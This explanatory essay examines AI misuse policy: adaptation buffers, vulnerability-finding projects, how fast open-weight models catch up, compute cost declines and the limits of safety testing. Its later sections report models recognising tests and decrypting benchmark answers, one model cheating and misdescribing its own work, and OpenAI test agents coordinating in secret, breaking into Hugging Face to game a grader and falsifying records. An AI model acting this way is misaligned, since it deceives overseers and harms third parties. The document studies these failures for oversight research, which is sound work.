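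Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay wide access to a new capability, for example by waiting to release model weights, or they can test and forecast better so that defenders start work earlier. Toner therefore sees some value in compulsory testing and even in temporary limits on access.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more systematic account of what to do with the time. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm once people have them. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that happens anyway.

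They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its files. The company can make the attempt more difficult by making staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also make stolen information less useful by keeping some false documents on its servers (remedy). The company can do all of this without knowing which model the criminal used or where it came from.

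Some of these measures would also work against misaligned AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through flaws in its software, and fixing those flaws earlier would have made the break-in harder for a human or an AI intruder. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. But better passwords and backup generators are unlikely to stop a system that can outthink everyone defending against it. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development.

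Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the broadest case for resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that programs for finding software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download many of these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools because software makers used them too and had better access to their own systems. During the transition, teenagers could take down some of the biggest sites on the internet. Better software and faster repairs solved the problem, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers.

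Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar trouble with AI, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs at places that can't afford them. They say this hasn't happened on the necessary scale because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. This explains past neglect well, but it is also a reason to worry about their plan, which relies on the kind of government work they say the United States does badly.

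### Deterring states and denying terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat the dangers separately, but they want lasting restrictions on what terrorists can obtain.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rivalry between states to prevent loss of control. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would want to stop a rival from racing to build superintelligence because the rival might lose control of the system, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. The government could steal secrets, secretly sabotage the training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. If every major power expects this response, none has much to gain from a reckless project.

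Terrorists are harder to deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would track every advanced AI chip much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not necessarily the best foreign spies. They would also check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous subjects such as virology. An international agreement would ban releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

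Hendrycks and colleagues would let people share a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They reserve strict limits for technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and they include biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in this group.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities that it would ban, and because governments couldn't verify that others had stopped. MIRI's draft treaty, published several months later, addresses verification with inspectors and chip tracking, but armed forces would still want those capabilities. Like MAIM, the deterrence plan in "Superintelligence Strategy", the treaty relies on the threat of force, though only as a last resort. Coalition members could disrupt a project that ignored sanctions. MAIM doesn't require an agreed limit on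 training, however, so each government must guess what its rivals will tolerate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as "High", compared with "Low" under a halt.

### Cheap attacks and lasting restrictions

Biological weapons are the hardest case for those who would rather adapt. A virus copies itself, and a vaccine takes time to develop and distribute. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks may be cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against. Even when defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. Power companies, for example, might need years to secure their systems against a method of attack that spreads in months.

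Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without controlling AI. The reply is strong, because a laboratory is much harder to copy than a file. But this approach also depends on denying people access to something, and a single failure could still kill a great many people.

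Toner accepts much of the objection about time. Toner writes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and possible loss of control, "I don't particularly like our chances". A new technique might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving defenders with no buffer.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that effectively enforcing lasting restrictions would require governments to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to capable models. This would affect students, scientists and companies that had done nothing wrong. One discovery that made training much cheaper could also defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan compare these restrictions with controls on nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation to enforce,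 even though uranium is hard to get.

MIRI and Toner reach different conclusions, but neither wants governments to end up monitoring ordinary people's computers. MIRI would halt the research that makes dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop, while Toner would give up trying to contain those capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues are in a more difficult position, because they want containment to last without a general ban on the research that makes containment harder.

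The best approach may depend on the kind of attack. Software makers can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, so preparing for hackers is a reasonable main strategy. Human bodies can't be patched that way, so long-lasting restrictions on a few biological capabilities are easier to justify.

### What defenders did with the time they had in 2026

Hacking is a test of whether defenders use an adaptation buffer when they get one. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and reported the flaws it found to the people who maintain them, who are often volunteers.

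The models found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), they had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including many that no outside firm had checked, and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed.

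The security company VulnCheck gives a bleaker count based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The total of 5,083 is almost exactly the number of reports on the dashboard, so about 400 of the flaws that VulnCheck counts only as reported have probably been fixed, perhaps without Anthropic updating their entries.

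The ledger and the dashboard show different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between 8 September and 2 November. Over roughly the same period, the number on the dashboard rose from 421, the figure given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), to 629.

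The backlog is growing even by the better figures. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to a post on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. By November, the share of reported flaws with a fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Some of the reports waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic says it lacks enough people to check its findings, so it now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. That gets reports out sooner but moves the work to people who may have even less time for it.

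Large companies seem to have done better. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times its usual number of fixes in its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Microsoft expected its monthly totals to keep growing, and in October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public ledger omits repairs partners make to their own products. Judging the whole project by the ledger would therefore be unfair.

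Giving defenders a powerful model early helped them find flaws, but many open-source projects then lacked the people to check and fix what they found. This is encouraging for Toner's approach, but only where defenders have staff and money. Governments that want to use an adaptation buffer well may need to pay maintainers before paying for more scanning.

A finished repair also has to reach the people who use the software. Hendrycks and colleagues call the delay in reaching them "patch lag" and note that some critical systems go without repairs for years, because they can't stop running or the software's maker has closed. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, that delay could use up much of the buffer.

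Attackers use only a small share of the flaws people find. VulnCheck knew of attacks using 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. For all published flaws, the share has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Defenders who can tell which flaws attackers are likely to use don't have to fix everything at once.

But the total number of recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. If the exploited share stayed the same, attackers used about twice as many flaws as the year before. The figures also include only attacks that somebody noticed, and Anthropic's share may be low partly because it withholds details while maintainers work on a fix.

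Anthropic has normally given maintainers 90 days, with possible extensions, before publishing details of a flaw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline may push well-funded companies to act faster, but if a volunteer already has dozens of unchecked reports, attackers could learn the details before the flaw is fixed.

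## How fast dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely held

Defenders' time to prepare ends when a dangerous ability spreads beyond the company that first developed it, and a regime that prevents misuse by restricting access can't work for long after that. Better training methods reduce the computation an ability requires, and cheaper chips reduce the price of that computation. Abilities also spread when a developer publishes its model's weights, which spares others the cost of training, or when someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation.

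### Less computation for the same ability

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained many small models to measure the fall in the computation needed to reach a given test score. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then tried the recipes and collections in different combinations. Over the period, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

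The largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. The rate may differ for larger models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques do little for small training runs, or even make them worse, but help more as the runs grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection follows the opposite pattern, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text and may gain less from selection.

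Comparisons between commercial models suggest much faster progress, but a single pair of models is weak evidence of the yearly rate because companies differ so much in efficiency at any one time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, after using perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in training. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. But in July 2025 alone, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 146 with about a hundredth of that. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

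Cheaper chips add to the effect of better methods. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the unmonitored computing power a group can have to the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Newer chips wouldn't raise that limit, but as chips get cheaper, more groups could afford to reach it.

Running a model takes much less equipment than training one. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A flexHEG regime would probably exempt those cards.

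### What sixteen chips could train

Suppose a small group owns sixteen H100s and keeps them running at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second for each chip. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so in that time the group can perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Now suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, 500 times as much. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the group has to wait *t* years, where:

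*r*^*t* = 500, so *t* = log 500 / log *r*

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait until one year's computation is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's small models | About 10 years |
| Threefold | 5.7 years |
| Tenfold | 2.7 years |

The training run would then take another year. The threefold and tenfold rates are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on which is closer to the true rate. At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train a model with this ability would also fall to MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years, and any company could then lawfully train one.

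The calculation may overstate what small groups can do, because it assumes that they learn the best methods as soon as anyone discovers them and that they have the data and skilled people to use them. If Davidson is right about small runs, small groups would also gain less from some new methods than a frontier company does.

An estimate of when a group could gain dangerous capabilities is too optimistic if it counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. A group can often get more out of a weaker model by letting it work for longer. The Decoder describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours with ten million.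 The group might therefore be able to do dangerous things sooner, using a model that took less than 10^26 FLOP, or the equivalent, to train.

The biggest omission is that the group may not need to train a model. Sixteen H100s would take about 29 years to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot has published the weights, so the group can download them.

### Weights that anyone can download

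How long the group must wait for a particular ability then depends mostly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as well as the open-weight model to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

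These figures are the shortest lag for each model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because it was still the best open-weight model and the date it was measured against hadn't changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise describes a gap that resets with every release cycle. Companies may also have had equally good private models before their releases, so the lag behind the best model in existence may be longer than the lag behind the best one on sale.

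For misuse, general scores matter less than particular abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results may exaggerate what either kind of model could do to a well-run company.

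In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the newer GLM-5.3 with Epoch AI's own hacking index. The table compares these estimates with the others.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
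| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 175 days (Ergo) at release |

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has also tracked hacking ability since early 2025. According to The Decoder, CAISI found that Chinese models were improving but were consistently behind American ones. Its scale measures the chance of completing a task, so the gap can't be converted directly into months. Comparing countries is also becoming a less reliable way to judge open-weight models, because American companies such as Amazon now publish strong ones.

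It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its own figures the lag has clearly shortened. Barry's estimate is higher than most of AISI's range, but the tests were different. AISI also warns that its July result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April. Still, every 2026 estimate in the table is seven months or less, so a regime that doesn't restrict open-weight releases shouldn't count on keeping a new hacking ability from criminals for much longer than seven months. AISI tested only hacking, so its figures can't be applied to biological weapons.

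Safeguards did little to slow AISI down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied after only a few more attempts. A long attack on the simulated network using DeepSeek's model would cost about $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with $85 for either of two Anthropic models, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

A small organisation could run even the strongest open-weight models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory, which would just fit on the sixteen H100s that the halt would leave unmonitored.

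### Copying a model through its answers

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training a new model to produce similar ones. The new model learns from finished solutions, so its developer can skip much of the trial and error that went into finding them. Distillation is a problem for a regime that relies on securing weights, because the copier doesn't need the weights and may need only an ordinary customer account.

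The company that runs the original model can look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions, or show only the model's final answers and not its reasoning. It can also refuse dangerous requests, which may limit what others can copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if the American models rarely gave outsiders a working attack to learn from. An ability that companies sell freely, such as ordinary programming, would then spread faster through distillation than one they withhold.

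Programming and hacking skills overlap, and a developer that distills another model can add the missing hacking skills through its own training. Better policing of accounts could make open-weight models lag further behind if their developers depend heavily on distillation, but it would achieve little if they mostly use their own methods.

### The acceleration of 2026

Frontier progress may have changed speed during the period that much of this evidence comes from. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on the company's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposes that developers use such figures to set shared safety standards.

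Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses data from OpenAI. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the newer rate raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct token by about 17% a year, up from 2%.

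Loss can fall because a company has found better methods or because it has paid for a bigger training run, which doesn't help a group with sixteen chips. The figures don't include the computation used to train each model, so they can't separate the two causes and don't show whether the cost of a given ability is also falling seven times as fast.

The jump may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that was already available. A catch-up like that would end, whereas faster progress driven by AI doing the research might continue. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to account for the jump better than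 this one does.

The measurement may be part of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the scores. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, although GPT-4 was released almost three years earlier and anyone who used both would have noticed a large difference. Most of that improvement came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

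Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, Lorica explains, is that developers who agreed to stop at a certain loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

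For misuse, the acceleration is therefore mainly evidence that new dangerous abilities could appear sooner. It is less clear whether they will also become cheap sooner. Patel and Han mention one reason to expect this, which is that an automated researcher could find many of the past improvements in training data by running experiments. If AI takes over that work, the tenfold row of the table may become more realistic than the threefold one.

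### Whether defenders can stay ahead

The falling cost of old abilities matters less if defenders always have newer models, as Aarne and Petrie expect. Toner gives the example of using Claude 5's knowledge of biology to develop vaccines against viruses that someone designed with Claude 4. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases, as part of a wider effort to adapt.

Closed models' lead over open-weight models is real but may be modest. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, which lets closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. It also finds that the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. That seems unlikely if part of their progress comes from copying closed models, but the lead is still too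 small for defenders to rely on comfortably.

Defenders also have to install the fixes their better models produce. Firefox's developers publish the browser's code, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update that contains it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim only had to click once. Defenders had already fixed the flaws, and GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but anyone still waiting for the update was vulnerable.

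An attacker can choose the weakest of many targets, while a defender has to protect all of its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two people who disagree about how much this matters. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, so a defender doesn't always need the best model. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

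How long a model remains useful to attackers probably depends on the victim. A company like Hugging Face can put a new defence into use within days, and most cloud services can update their customers' software for them. Hospitals and power companies may take so long to patch their systems that an attacker could still use a two-year-old model against them.

### Careless developers

Making powerful AI cheaper raises the risk of accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers what happens after a responsible group builds an AGI it can control. Other people will eventually be able to build AGI too, and some of them will be careless. They may not know about the first group's precautions, or may think them unnecessary. One of their systems could then get out of control without anyone intending harm.

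Byrnes thinks that in many scenarios the first group's AGI would fail to protect everyone else. Attack may be easier than defence, and the defending system may lack the resources it needs. Its owners may also not trust it enough to let it act quickly and on a large scale. An out-of-control system would not have the tight limits that a responsible group is likely to place on its AGI.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this problem, and sees only extreme options left. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Another is to hand defence over to a friendly AGI that no longer accepts human correction. A third is to build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe has convinced everyone it is needed. Byrnes considers none of these likely to happen.

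The risk of a disastrous accident rises with the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 1% chance of such an accident each year. The chance of at least one in a year is then about 5% with five developers and 63% with a hundred. The newcomers may well be less careful than the first five, which would raise the risk further.

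The argument is weaker if safety methods spread along with capabilities. If researchers find a training method that reliably produces a controllable system and costs no more than the alternatives, free software might include it by default, and even careless developers would then use it. Byrnes's concern applies mainly if the safe method is slower, costs more or makes the system less useful, because then some people will skip it.

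If Byrnes is right, monitoring frontier AI protects people only for a limited time, because the compute needed to train a system that can escape human control will fall, as it does for any other capability. If that ability first appeared at 10^26 FLOP, the earlier calculation would give governments three to ten years before sixteen chips could train such a system. A single project or a testing law could help make the first AGI safe in that time, but governments would still need a way to deal with everyone who built one later.

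### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful missing number is how much the computation needed for a given dangerous ability falls each year. Measuring it would require repeating Patel and Han's experiment with much larger models and with tests of hacking or biology instead of easy questions. Davidson asks AI companies to publish their own data on algorithmic progress, which would be cheaper than having outsiders repeat the work. The figures should cover training runs of several sizes, to show how much of the progress reaches small groups, and should include reinforcement learning and the computation spent during use. If the requirement fell less than twofold a year, it would be plausible to contain newly trained models for a decade, provided nobody published the weights of a dangerous one, but a tenfold yearly fall would shorten that period to about three years.

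To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the dates on which each first passes the same test of a dangerous capability are more useful than average scores on general tests. AISI already makes this comparison for hacking, but its test networks need active defenders before the results are good evidence about real attacks. Companies would also have to disclose when their private models passed, because the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare before a capability spreads, could have begun then.

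An experiment could measure the effect of distillation by training two otherwise identical models, one with another model's answers and one without. If the distilled model were much better at hacking, stricter control of customer accounts would be very valuable.

Whether a lag is long enough also depends on how quickly defenders act. Seven months is plenty for a company that installs software fixes within a week, but too short for a hospital that takes two years, so governments would need figures for each kind of organisation they want to protect.

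## What testing can show, and whether harm waits for release

All three regimes rely on someone judging a model safe. A single project would have to make that judgement before training a larger model. A chip might hold back a model's weights until the model had passed set tests. Testing laws call for developers and outside evaluators to make the judgement around the time of release. The judgement is useful only if tests can detect the danger and are run before the harm occurs.

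### Abilities and behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might ask it to find a flaw in a program and write a working attack. The result matters mainly for misuse, because a criminal can only get help that the model is able to give.

A behaviour test measures what a model does when it has the chance to do something its developers don't want. For example, testers might set a task that the model can't finish honestly and see whether it cheats. These tests matter mainly for misalignment. A model's capability doesn't determine how it behaves, so behaviour tests and capability tests can't replace each other.

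Both kinds of test are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a test computer clearly can do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Extra time alone made a large difference in the Lyptus Research study of hacking.

Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

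Sometimes a test measures the wrong ability. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score earned that way is poor evidence that the model searches well, though it does show that the model can identify a test and decrypt its answers, which is perhaps more worrying.

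If a capability test leaves room for doubt, a cautious government can assume the model has the dangerous ability and require safeguards anyway. The equivalent for behaviour is to treat every model as untrustworthy and contain it. That policy is reasonable but depends on effective containment, which failed at OpenAI in July.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 independent chances to misbehave, and it never does. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is:

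(1 − *p*)^10,000

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials of a system and see no failures. If the system fails at a rate of *p* per trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.0003. At any higher rate, the testers would very probably have seen at least one failure, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

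| Independent trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The limit is a worst case, and the model might never fail. How much the worst case matters depends on the kind of failure. Society could tolerate 300,000 cases of a model exaggerating how well it did a task, but one escape from its developer's control might be too many.

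The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. A developer might run each of 100 scenarios 100 times. If the scenario largely determines how the model behaves, this is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the limit is about 3%. The scenarios also have to be a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Models that recognise a test

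Even this limit no longer holds if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the 10,000 trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 5,700 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about 5 in 10,000, or some 530,000 failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every trial, 10,000 passes are compatible with any failure rate in real use. Testers usually can't be sure which case applies.

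The 43% figure is real, but it measures something slightly different. It comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

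Earlier cards from 2026 also report that models frequently recognize tests, but they use different measures, so the numbers don't form a single trend. *Overview*, a guide to the April card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from a 2,300-session behavioural audit. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

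None of these figures measures how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. peralice gave it a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

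This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that honesty mattered, in which case the model was following it as an instruction. Either way, the 7% would be a bad guide to what the model does when nobody mentions a benchmark.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model, and at first it looked remarkably honest. A closer look at some of the runs marked as cheating showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. On an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have weaknesses, it exploited them. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly on the kind of temptation that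 is easy to identify as a trap. If so, the better test score was largely a fact about the test.

### The test that became an attack

The Hugging Face break-in took place during a capability test. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking. It also let some of them work far longer than its products allow.

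In an investigation METR published in August 2026, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave the others hundreds of assignments.

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents were looking for a general way to make the grader accept work it should have failed, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others useful information.

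The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This is a problem for calculations that treat each test as an independent trial. A developer could test 10,000 agents one at a time and see no failures, then have hundreds fail together because one found a way to contact the rest.

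The agents also recognised that they were being tested, but they still misbehaved. They focused on how an automated grader would score them and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Recognising a test can evidently make a model's behaviour worse when the model is strongly driven to score well.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for reaching the right answer by an unintended route. This made them more likely to try such routes again. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that agents probed the surrounding computer systems more often as the run went on.

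OpenAI had a good opportunity to stop in June. On the 27th, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an earlier run of the same hacking test and saw that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages, but those on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed hacking tests on the 7th. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

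The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. Its readings often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the falsifications found were small and easy to spot. The main events are well established because OpenAI's own account matches on them, but there may be more that neither investigation found.

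### What a rule tied to release would have changed

About 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

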